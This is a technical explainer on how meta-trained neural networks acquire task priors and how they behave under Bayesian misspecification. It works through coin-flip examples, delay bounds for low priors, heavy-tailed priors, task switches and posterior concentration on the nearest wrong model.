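# Meta-learned priors under misspecification: what a learner does when the evidence conflicts with its task prior

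## How does training on many tasks give a network a prior?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many tasks so that it can later learn a new one from little data. In one widely used form, engineers train a single neural network on many short problems and then fix its weights. After that, the network can learn about a new problem only from its context, the observations it has received so far, and can store what it learns only in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning. Large language models do something similar when they continue a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

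A few observations never determine what comes next. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone continues it with 5, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 29 as the next. Preferring 5 reflects a bias about which rules are likely. Bayesian statistics expresses such a bias as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rule before any evidence is seen. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior by multiplying each rule's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability that the rule would produce the observations, and rescaling the products to sum to one.

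A meta-trained network learns a task prior from its training tasks and applies it to every new problem. This prior can mislead the network when the new problem is of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Statisticians call such a mismatch between a learner's assumptions and the process that generates the data misspecification. People who study learning algorithms that arise inside trained networks care about it because such a network keeps learning after its designers stop training it, relying on a prior that perhaps nobody chose or inspected. A network with a poor prior can appear faultless on familiar tasks and still draw confident, wrong conclusions on others.

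### From a stream of tasks to a Bayesian predictor

Meta-training for prediction takes four steps, which a coin makes concrete.

1. Draw a task at random from a fixed distribution of tasks. For coins, draw a bias θ, the probability of heads.
2. Generate a sequence of observations from that task, say 32 flips. The network never sees θ.
3. Have the network predict each flip from the flips before it, and adjust the weights to reduce the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually came next.
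4. Repeat with fresh tasks, often millions of times, and then freeze the weights.

Nothing in this recipe mentions Bayes' rule. It comes in through the loss. Let P(θ) be the share of training episodes that use task θ, and P(x | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. An onlooker who watches the stream without knowing the tasks sees x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Now let q(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the whole sequence, the product of its one-step predictions. Its average loss is

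−Σ P(x) log q(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q),

with this sum running over sequences. H(P), the entropy, depends only on the training stream, so no choice of weights can change it. The other term is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using q to predict data that come from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals P. The best possible network therefore reproduces the mixture P(x).

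A mixture sounds like a static average over tasks, and Ortega and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Condition it on a context, and the forecast for the next observation becomes

P(next | context) = Σ P(θ | context) P(next | θ, context).

This is the posterior predictive, the average of the forecasts under each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability. The weights change with each observation, so the predictor adapts.

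Among the training episodes that begin with a particular context, tasks that often produce that context supply more episodes than tasks that seldom do, in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. The network is trained to predict the observations that follow. These already come from the posterior predictive, so the network only has to fit them. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered".

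Two later papers restate this result. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) shows that any predictor's excess loss over the Bayesian predictor equals its KL divergence from the Bayesian predictor, so researchers can measure how far a network is from Bayesian without knowing which task produced which sequence. For continuous quantities, *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) divides the number line into bins, and the best network gives each bin its posterior predictive probability.

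This describes the best possible network, but a real one has finite capacity, finite training and an imperfect optimiser. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the total error into two parts for squared-error loss, where the ideal prediction is the posterior mean. The first is the "Bayes gap", the distance between the trained network and the ideal predictor. The second is the posterior variance, which no network could remove because the context leaves the task uncertain. For a simplified transformer that averages its examples with equal weight, they prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap that falls as the number and length of the training sequences grow.

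The loss weights each context by how often it appears in training. A bad prediction after a context that appears once in a million episodes adds almost nothing to the average loss, and one after a context that never appears adds nothing. The derivation therefore determines the ideal predictor on the contexts that training produces, but its guarantee is weak when a new task produces contexts that were rare in training, and it doesn't cover contexts that never appeared.

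### A coin whose prior nobody wrote down

Suppose that step 1 draws the bias uniformly between 0 and 1. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the likelihood of a bias θ is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. Because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. It is a Beta(6, 28) distribution, and its mean, 6/34 or about 0.176, is the posterior predictive probability of heads. The raw frequency is 5/32, or about 0.156. In general, the predictive probability is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), as though the learner had seen one head and one tail before the first real flip.

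A different training distribution changes the ideal prediction from the same 32 flips. If the designers draw biases from a Beta(1, 5) distribution, which favours coins that mostly land tails, the ideal prediction is 6/38, about 0.158. Before any flips, the two predictors differ much more, at 1/2 and 1/6. The 32 flips nearly erase that difference, as evidence does when the prior hasn't ruled out the right answer.

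In both networks, the prior exists only as a pattern in the predictions, not as a stored table of probabilities. Under the uniform prior, the predictor gives probability 1/2 to a first head, 2/3 to a second head after the first, and 3/4 to a third. The product of these, 1/4, is the probability of three heads in a row, and it equals the average of θ³ over the prior. Runs of other lengths give the averages of the other powers of θ, and on the interval from 0 to 1 all these averages together determine the distribution. Someone with access to every prediction could therefore reconstruct the prior without looking inside the network, but a handful of predictions would not be enough.

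To predict coin flips as an exact Bayesian predictor would, a network needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. These two counts are the task's sufficient statistics, meaning that they keep all the information from past flips that is relevant to the forecast.

### Do trained networks get there?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 kinds of task simple enough for the exact Bayesian answer to be computed. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network forecast coin flips, three-sided dice, exponential waiting times or Gaussian readings. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picked one of two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry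 a memory state from one step to the next.

For the prediction tasks, the team gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their forecasts over the episode. For the bandits, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards. Across ten training runs and 500 episodes per task, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian agents. Separate runs started out behaving differently but converged on the same behaviour. In the paper's plotted examples, networks trained on 20 steps also stayed close to the Bayesian agents over 30.

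Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the two kinds of agent also compute alike. They trained a small auxiliary network to translate the internal states of one agent into states of the other, and checked whether the translated states gave the same outputs. Translating LSTM states into Bayesian states worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable. They suspect that the LSTMs store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian predictor in the same state but may leave an LSTM in different states. This structural evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks often had states that translated well. A large random network tends to record its whole input history, and a translator can extract the counts from that.

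More recent comparisons on the training distribution agree. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer on tasks whose prior was itself drawn at random for each dataset, and found it very close to the exact Bayesian estimator wherever that estimator was easy to compute. Mikulik and colleagues likewise tested on the training distribution, drawing every test task from the prior that had generated the training tasks. They add that a network should match the optimal solution if it can represent that solution and training converges to it, but that either condition may fail in harder domains. Their study established that meta-training can give a network the right prior, but did not examine what the network does when that prior is wrong.

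### Reading a prior from generated sequences

A researcher who compares only average predictions cannot always tell which posterior a network has in effect adopted, because different posteriors can give the same average. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with a small regression problem. The task is a pair of coefficients, and the context is a single data point with inputs (1, 1) and output 1. A Gaussian prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives extra weight to coefficients near zero, both lead to a posterior with mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 on average for the new inputs (1, −1). But the forecast has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

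Their remedy is predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from Bayesian statistics that needs only the network's next-step predictions. To apply it to the coin, we give the network the 32 flips, sample a 33rd from its prediction, append it, sample a 34th, and continue for a long time. The share of heads in the completed sequence is one draw of θ. We then repeat the process many times from the same 32 flips. The draws differ because random sampling leads each continuation to a different long-run frequency, and their histogram approximates the network's implicit posterior. If we start with no flips, the histogram approximates its implicit prior.

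De Finetti's theorem justifies this. If a predictor gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order, and this holds for sequences of every length, then it behaves exactly as if it had first drawn a hidden task from some prior and then generated independent observations from that task. For a coin, the hidden task is the long-run share of heads. A long enough continuation therefore reveals which task the network was in effect generating from.

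In the coin experiment, Aswadi and colleagues recovered a nearly flat prior and, after 5 heads and 27 tails, a posterior close to Beta(6, 28). They then studied three richer task families: draws of coloured balls from urns, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. For each family, they drew a small set of tasks from a broad distribution and trained only on that set. With eight training tasks for urns and regression, and four for Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the training set, and the posterior after a familiar context matched the one Bayes' rule gives with that set as the prior. The match was roughest for Markov chains.

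A network can learn a prior over only the particular tasks it saw in training, leaving out the tasks between them, even if its designers hoped it would learn the broader distribution those tasks came from. This is more direct evidence about the network's prior than agreement between predictions.

Predictive Monte Carlo relies on de Finetti's condition, which a trained network satisfies only approximately, and nobody can yet verify that the approximation is good enough. In the regression experiment, an unfamiliar context produced a posterior that matched neither reference, and Aswadi and colleagues cannot say whether the network had departed from both or the method had failed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) builds part of the condition into a small transformer by giving it no information about position, so it cannot tell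 one ordering of the flips from another. This satisfies the condition for the flips already in the context, but the theorem requires more. It is unknown whether predictive Monte Carlo also works for large language models.

### Does meta-learning install the intended prior?

Researchers disagree more sharply about a different kind of meta-learning, in which the network adapts to a new task by changing its weights. The standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. In each round, it copies the network, trains the copy on a little data from one task, measures the copy's errors on more data from that task, and adjusts the original's weights so that the next copy would learn faster. The resulting weights are a good starting point for ordinary training.

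McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, deliberately transferred a prior to a network using MAML. They specified a probability distribution over formal languages that favours languages with short descriptions. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". They sampled 25,000 languages from this distribution and meta-trained an LSTM on them. To learn 56 languages withheld from meta-training, the network needed roughly as few strings as a symbolic Bayesian learner built for the purpose. The same architecture with random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

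Faster learning alone would not show that the network had acquired the intended bias, so McCoy and Griffiths removed features from the meta-training distribution and trained again. Without recursion, the network did much worse on languages that need recursion. Removing synchrony, which ties distant parts of a string together, lowered performance on languages that need both recursion and synchrony. The effects on English text were less orderly, and a predicted link between synchrony and the tendency to expect repeated sentences did not appear. They conclude that the method gives the network the target bias reliably within the meta-training distribution and less predictably beyond it.

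Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the network acquires a preference for simplicity. They built 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity and meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. The two groups did equally well, although the second should have done worse if meta-training copied the distribution of languages into the network. They then meta-trained networks on a single language, such as the one whose strings have equal runs of a, b and c. In some cases this helped as much as meta-training on all 5,000, even though a Bayesian learner whose prior put all its probability on one language could never learn another.

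Goodale and colleagues argue that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms, especially counters, that later training can use. GRUs, a type of network that cannot represent counters, gained nothing from the same meta-training, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers did not look inside the networks for a counter, and they concede that their "complex" distribution favours middling complexity. McCoy and Griffiths's removal experiments do not settle whether meta-training sets prior weights or builds mechanisms, because removing recursion from the distribution both lowers the prior weight of recursive languages and gives the network less occasion to build the mechanisms for them.

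*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating starting weights as a prior, on principle as well as on the evidence. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses that continues to influence the learner as data arrive. Starting weights are a single point, and nothing in the training objective refers back to them. McCoy and Griffiths cite the standard reply, *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a few steps of gradient descent trade off fitting the data against staying near the starting point. In linear regression with squared error, stopping early is exactly equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on that point. For nonlinear networks the prior is only implicit,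 and no theorem guarantees that it matches the distribution that generated the tasks. Well and colleagues emphasize this gap, and add that McCoy and Griffiths set the stopping point by hand.

They also trained McCoy and Griffiths's published model for longer than the original 6 to 15 passes over each new language's data. With about 50 more passes, the loss on fresh strings rose, most visibly in languages that allow a large variety of strings. A Bayesian learner does not overfit merely because it computes for longer. A second experiment used strings with n copies of a followed by n copies of b. After 1,000 training strings, the longest with n = 16, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38 but failed beyond that, so it had generalised past its training data without learning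 the rule. The symbolic learner had found the rule and would be right for any n.

McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but seem not to have published a reply. Their gain in data efficiency still holds, and Well and colleagues accept that MAML may be a good way to choose starting weights. The stronger claim, that the network then holds the designers' prior and updates it as a Bayesian would, looks doubtful on this evidence. The wider programme continues with *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), which trains transformers on synthetic data from a Bayesian model and then fine-tunes them on human behaviour.

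The dispute matters less for networks that learn in context. McCoy and Griffiths distinguish their gradient-based method from the memory-based kind. An in-context learner's weights are frozen, so it has no second round of training that could overfit, require a stopping point or use a new objective that omits the prior. The log-loss argument applies directly to the network's predictions, and comparisons such as that of Mikulik and colleagues check the result. One worry still applies, because log-loss averaged over a training distribution is dominated by common cases and can hide failure on uncommon ones.

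### Rare tasks and absent tasks

"Uncommon" covers two situations that have very different consequences under Bayes' rule. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 training coins are fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. The biased coin is a low-prior task, with a starting probability of 0.001. Each head multiplies its odds against the fair coin by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2. If the learner is given the biased coin, enough flips will eventually make that coin the more probable of the two.

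Now suppose that the coin on the table lands heads seven times in ten, and no training coin did. This coin is an off-support task because it lies outside the prior's support, the set of tasks to which the prior gives positive probability. Bayes' rule multiplies its prior probability of zero by the likelihood, so its probability stays zero however many flips follow. Under a continuous prior, every exact bias has probability zero, so the support is instead the set of biases whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. The support of a uniform prior includes every possible bias, but it still excludes a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, since no fixed bias describes it.

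Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume the "realizable" case, in which the true process is among the hypotheses. This assumption holds for a task with low prior probability but not for one outside the prior's support. Given enough evidence, an exact Bayesian learner can come to favor a rare task, but no amount of evidence will make it assign any probability to a task its prior excludes.

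## How much evidence does it take to overcome a low prior?

For an exact Bayesian learner, the delay that a low prior causes grows only with the logarithm of the task's rarity. This is easiest to see when Bayes' rule compares two tasks, the true one and a rival, by their odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of observation 1 × likelihood ratio of observation 2 × …

Each likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the true task divided by its probability under the rival. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so a low prior becomes a fixed debt and each observation pays off part of it. When the data come from the true task, the average payment is the KL divergence between the two tasks. The odds are even once the payments cover the debt, which gives a rule of thumb:

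observations needed ≈ log(1/prior) / KL divergence per observation.

Strictly, the numerator should be the log of the prior odds against the true task, but for a rare task the two are almost equal. If there are several rival tasks, the one most similar to the true task usually takes longest to eliminate.

### One coin in a million

Suppose a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses this pair as a case where symmetry favors equal priors. Suppose instead that only one training coin in a million was of the two-thirds kind, and that the learner now faces one. Each head is twice as probable under the two-thirds coin as under the common one, so it doubles the odds in favor of the two-thirds coin, which is one bit of evidence. Each tail removes one bit. Since two-thirds of the flips are heads, the average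 gain is a third of a bit per flip. A million is about 2²⁰, so reaching even odds takes 20 bits, or about 60 flips. At one in a trillion, it takes 40 bits, or about 120 flips.

The learner needs heads to outnumber tails by 20, which takes 60 flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

The learner's forecasts barely move for much of this time. After 30 typical flips (20 heads and 10 tails), the probability of the true coin has risen a thousandfold, but only to about one in a thousand, and the forecast probability of another head has gone from 0.333 to 0.334. From the forecasts alone, the learner might appear to be ignoring the data. Between roughly the 40th and 80th flips, the probability of the true coin climbs from 1% to 99%.

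Two recent theorems support the rule of thumb. Wakayama and Suzuki consider a mixture of task families and bound the error from not yet knowing which family is true. Their bound includes the prior odds against the true family, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. That factor shrinks at half the rate that the rule of thumb suggests, so the guarantee needs about twice as many examples to take effect. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) covers continuous families and sequences whose observations depend on one another. It bounds the average distance between the true task and the tasks with the most posterior weight. The leading term is again proportional to log(1/prior) divided by the number of observations, but the prior here is a density instead of a probability.

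### What the delay costs

Hutter shows that the learner's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most log(1/prior), where the prior is the one the learner gave the true task, however long the sequence. The Bayesian mixture P(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the true task's prior times the probability of the sequence under that task. P(x) is therefore at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

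For the one-in-a-million coin, the ceiling is about 20 bits. This matches the earlier count, because a learner that still predicts with the wrong coin loses a third of a bit per flip, which adds up to 20 bits over 60 flips. After that it loses almost nothing. The total excess loss so far equals the number of bits by which the true task's probability has risen, and a probability that starts at one in a million can rise by only about 20 bits before it reaches one.

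Hutter derives related bounds for other kinds of loss. If the learner must predict each flip, it will predict tails until the odds are even and make about 40 mistakes, while someone who knew the coin's bias would make about 20.

Under a continuous prior, Hutter's bound is no longer constant. It contains the logarithm of one over the prior density at the true task, plus, for each unknown parameter, a term that grows with half the logarithm of the number of observations. This growth is slow, so a learner with a uniform prior over all possible biases loses only about 4 bits in the first thousand flips of the two-thirds coin. The learner whose prior included just two coins, with nearly all the weight on the wrong one, loses five times as much.

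### When a modest cost becomes a serious one

The delay is only sixty flips because the two coins are easy to tell apart. If the common coin is fair and the rare one lands heads 51% of the time, each flip gives about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average, and a one-in-a-million prior takes about 69,000 flips to overcome. The excess log-loss is still at most 20 bits, since each forecast is only slightly wrong. But a learner that must identify the coin, perhaps because the right action depends on it, can be wrong for most of those 69,000 flips.

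The number of examples can be a poor guide to the amount of evidence. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) varied the two separately. Their hidden task was to add, subtract or multiply two numbers modulo 17, with equal priors on the three operations and a 5% error rate in the answers. An example with inputs 0 and 0 fits all three operations, so it provides no evidence. An example for which the operations give three different answers provides 7.8 bits on average. By the rule of thumb, three such examples would overcome a one-in-a-million prior, but if only a quarter of the examples were informative, the learner would need about ten in total.

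Tong and colleagues compared an exact Bayesian predictor with five small transformers, using equal priors throughout. When a quarter of the examples were informative, the probability the exact predictor gave the two wrong operations fell to 0.22 after four examples and 0.012 after sixteen. The transformers' error was 0.56 after four examples and 0.29 after sixteen. Part of this lag may come from their training, which rarely included contexts full of zeros. But they also lagged when every example was informative, with an error of 0.18 after four examples, compared with 0.0003 for the exact predictor. Networks like these need more observations than the Bayesian calculation predicts.

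Language models also respond more to the information in their examples than to the number of examples. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen-235B-A22B pairs of countries and sports and asked it to complete a new pair. Increasing the number of examples from two to eight lowered accuracy from 27% to 20% when several rules could explain the pairs, but raised it from 42% to 60% when the pairs singled out one rule. Noise weakens evidence in a similar way. In an experiment with three families of regression tasks, Wakayama and Suzuki found that noisier readings slowed the identification of the right family. Copies add no evidence, and a network can learn to discount them. Tong and colleagues trained transformers on prompts in which some instructions were copies of others, and the transformers learned to respond to the number of distinct instructions rather than the total number.

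An episode may also end before the learner has enough evidence. Mikulik and colleagues used episodes of 20 steps. In 20 flips, the evidence for the two-thirds coin would typically reach less than 7 of the 20 bits needed for even odds, and only an unbroken run of heads would supply all 20. If a network were trained on this mixture of coins in episodes of that length, such a run would occur about once in 1.7 billion episodes. The network would get almost no training in abandoning the common coin, so its behaviour in a longer episode would depend on how it happened to generalise.

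Longer episodes give the network the practice it needs, but training may still not teach it to use a very small probability. In an episode of 200 flips with the rare coin, a network that had never learned about that coin would lose about 67 bits, while a Bayesian predictor would lose 20. Since the rare coin appears in one episode in a million, this difference changes the average loss by about 0.00005 bits out of a total of about 184, which gives gradient descent a very weak training signal.

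Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that small networks may never learn rare tasks. They trained networks of different widths on 32 regression tasks of unequal frequency. Each network kept the features that most reduced the average loss, which favours common tasks, and ten times more training did not recover the others. The team then withheld a rare task and reintroduced it at intervals. Narrow networks learned a little of it each time but lost it as updates from common tasks overwrote it, while wide networks retained it. Similarly, when the team added new tasks to the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

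The regression networks had a separate output layer for each task and never had to infer the task from context, so the experiment does not measure a task prior directly. Still, a network that has no features for a task is unlikely to recognise it from a few observations, so its effective prior for that task could be far below the task's frequency in training. Tong and colleagues make a similar point about instructions that were paired with a task so rarely that they are "effectively unsupported for the learned model". If the effective prior is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite delay. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) explain in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that the posterior then typically gathers around the closest task that the prior allows.

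### Slow and overconfident at once

Slow learning would do less harm if the learner's reported uncertainty were accurate, but it can be inaccurate even when the prior includes the truth. Suppose the task is to estimate an unknown number, the learner's prior for that number is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each reading adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. The true number is 20, and ten readings average 20.

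Bayes' rule weights the prior and each reading by its precision, which is one over its variance. Here the prior has the same precision as one reading, so it counts as one extra reading of 0. The estimate is (10 × 20 + 0)/11, or 18.2. The precisions add up to 11, so the stated error, which is the standard deviation of the posterior, is 1/√11, or 0.30. The true value is six stated errors from the estimate. Under the learner's posterior, the probability of an error at least that large is about one in 600 million.

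The stated error depends only on the number of readings. Ten readings that averaged 0.2 would also have given 0.30, even though 0.2 is close to the average the learner expected and 20 is 19 standard deviations away from it. Surprising readings don't increase the error because the model fixes the spread of the prior and the size of the noise in advance, so no reading can count as evidence that either figure is wrong.

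More readings help, but slowly. After n readings that average 20, the learner's estimate is 20/√(n + 1) stated errors from the truth. It takes 99 readings to bring the estimate within two stated errors and 399 to bring it within one. These figures are for exact inference. A network trained on numbers from this prior would almost certainly never have seen one near 20, so it might respond differently.

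### Priors that give way

The problem in this example comes from the prior's tails, the regions far from its centre. A normal prior pulls the estimate toward its centre in proportion to the distance between them, so the pull grows as the data disagree more with the prior. A heavy-tailed prior gives distant values more probability, and its pull fades far from the centre. Replacing the normal prior with a Student's t-distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same variance changes the estimate from the same ten readings to 19.98, with a stated error of 0.32. The stated error is almost the same as before, but it is now about right because the learner has in effect discarded its prior.

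Philip Dawid analysed in 1973 what happens to a posterior as an observation becomes extreme, and O'Hagan and Pericchi review the later work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012). They object to the usual normal models because these produce a compromise between conflicting sources that may agree with neither. The estimate of 18.2, for example, is 18 standard deviations from the prior mean and almost six standard errors from the average of the readings. With heavy-tailed models, the posterior typically follows one source and discounts the other, wholly or partly, as the conflict grows.

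When the prior and the data conflict, the learner rejects whichever has the heavier tails. With a normal prior and heavy-tailed noise, a single reading of 20 would move the estimate only to about 0.2, because the learner would treat the reading as an outlier. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explicitly assumes that the data can be trusted and so gives the heavy tails to the prior. Gagnon also wants the new prior to lead to much the same conclusions as the old one when there is no conflict.

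In their work on using earlier data in clinical trials, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi call light-tailed conjugate priors, such as the normal prior above, "dogmatic". They point out that people may know a good deal about a prior's centre and spread but very little about its tails, which are crucial when prior and data conflict. Meta-training has a similar weakness, since the tails of a network's task prior come from the rarest episodes in its training.

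The two priors also differ in their effect on learning. In Azizian and Hasan's bound, the prior's contribution grows with the square of the true value's distance from the prior's centre under a normal prior, but only with the logarithm of that distance under a t-distribution. For a true value of 20, the log of one over the prior density is about 290 bits under the normal prior above and about 18 under the t-distribution. They also trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from priors of equal variance and tested them on tasks shifted away from the centre. The normal prior gave the best results for small shifts and the heavier-tailed priors for large ones. The heavier-tailed priors lost this advantage when there were few training tasks, so choosing a training distribution involves a trade-off.

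These tests support the theory's prediction about tails, but they do not show that a trained network discards its prior as completely as the exact calculation does. The theorems on conflict offer little help here, because O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that existing results do not cover models as complex as those in routine use, and a transformer is more complex still.

### When the task changes partway through

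A prior can also be wrong about whether the task changes over time. Suppose a learner gives the one-third and two-thirds coins equal probability and assumes that the coin never changes within an episode. After 300 flips of the two-thirds coin, it has about 100 bits of evidence for that coin. If someone then swaps the coins, each flip removes a third of a bit on average, so the learner needs about 300 more flips to return to even odds. This recovery time grows in proportion to the number of flips before the swap.

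During those 300 flips it loses about 100 bits compared with a predictor informed of the swap. The log(1/prior) ceiling does not limit this loss, because the prior assigned zero probability to a sequence with a swap in it.

If the prior includes a 1% chance of a swap before each flip, the odds that the learner carries into the next flip can never exceed 99 to 1, or 6.6 bits, however strong the past evidence. So it recovers from a swap in about 20 flips or fewer. The earlier ceiling on total excess loss also applies here. The actual history, with one swap in 600 flips, has a prior probability of about one in 80,000, so the excess loss is at most about 16 bits. When no swap occurs, allowing for one adds about 4 bits of loss over 300 flips.

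Networks with fixed weights can learn this kind of flexibility. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) meta-trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on sequences of 256 coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at hidden points. Each task was a whole pattern of switching points and biases. For two priors over where the switches fall, they could compare the networks with an exact Bayesian predictor. One of these priors puts a switch at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then does the same at the midpoint of each half, and so on.

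The best training run of each architecture came close to the exact predictor, although simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on the midpoint prior. The networks adapted quickly after a switch, which a standard estimator that assumes a single fixed bias cannot do because it averages over all past flips. The rigidity in the coin example therefore comes from the task prior, not the frozen weights.

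The networks also learned when to expect a switch, and those trained on regular intervals predicted the timing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues then tested networks trained on the midpoint prior on segments of random length. Overall, these networks performed slightly better than the exact predictor for the midpoint prior, but the ones that had matched it most closely on sequences like those in training seemed the least robust.

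## What does the learner conclude when the true task has zero prior probability?

A task with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the learner observes. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised assigning probability 0 only to what logic excludes and probability 1 only to what logic guarantees, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell appealed to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese deserved a probability of one in a million, because with a probability of zero, no number of astronauts carrying samples of the cheese could persuade you.

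Meta-training almost unavoidably breaks Cromwell's rule, because no training stream can produce every possible task. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) states the rule for continuous priors as requiring positive probability on every neighbourhood of every parameter value. The uniform prior over coin biases meets this requirement, yet it excludes a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

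The posterior has to sum to one, so the learner divides all its confidence among the tasks that the prior allows, even though all of them are wrong.

### The nearest wrong answer

Suppose training used two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 60%, and the learner is then given a fair coin. A head is three times as probable under the 0.6 coin as under the 0.2 coin, so it triples the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin. A tail is half as probable, so it halves them. Each pair of one head and one tail therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one, in favour of the 0.6 coin, even though the coin is fair. If chance produces only 45 heads, the odds still favour the 0.6 coin by about 82,000 to one.

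The general rule extends the one for low-prior tasks. For any two allowed tasks A and B, each observation changes the log-odds of A against B by an average of

KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A).

If A is the true task, the second term is zero and the rule is unchanged. The fair coin's divergence is 0.32 bits per flip from the 0.2 coin and 0.03 from the 0.6 coin, so the 0.6 coin gains about 0.29 bits per flip on the 0.2 coin. Even if only one training coin in a million were a 0.6 coin, its posterior probability would match the 0.2 coin's after about 68 flips. Evidence can therefore overcome a low prior on a wrong task as quickly as a low prior on the right one.

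Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but can contain several values when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very flexible models. They proved that the posterior gathers near the allowed distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided that the prior puts enough probability close to those distributions and the model isn't too complex for the amount of data. Ramamoorthi and colleagues showed why the second condition matters by constructing examples in which the posterior fails to gather near the closest distribution even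 though the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of it.

A prior that excludes the true task can be harmless. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true regression curve. In other cases, such a prior can make the learner's predictions useless. When the learner with a uniform prior over biases sees the strictly alternating coin, its posterior concentrates around a bias of 1/2. It becomes more certain about the bias, but it gives heads a probability of about 1/2 on every flip and so loses about one bit per flip on a perfectly predictable sequence.

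The posterior does not reveal this because it only compares allowed tasks with one another. A separate check of fit would reveal it. For example, 500 heads in 1,000 flips is about 6.5 standard deviations below the 600 expected from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The learner in the first example would still be almost certain that it had such a coin.

For coins and other data with finitely many outcomes, there are results to support the idea that a learner's conclusions will be close to right if its nearest allowed model is close enough to the truth. For continuous measurements, closeness alone does not guarantee this. Owhadi and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change to the model can then produce almost any conclusion. A continuous model gives any exact set of readings almost no probability, so a tiny amount of extra probability placed exactly where the readings fell can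 outweigh everything else. This is a worst case, because somebody would have to tailor the change to the data.

### Nearest for which purpose?

KL divergence measures the expected extra log-loss from using the wrong distribution, and log-loss is largest when an event occurs that the forecaster considered nearly impossible. A decision may depend on a different measure of error. Suppose a machine breaks down on 10% of days, and training included only machines that break down on 0.1% or 30% of days. Numerically, 0.1% is closer to 10%, but its KL divergence is about three times as large, at 0.53 bits per day against 0.17, because breakdowns would be very rare at that rate. After 100 days with ten breakdowns, the data favour the 30% machine by more than 70 billion to one.

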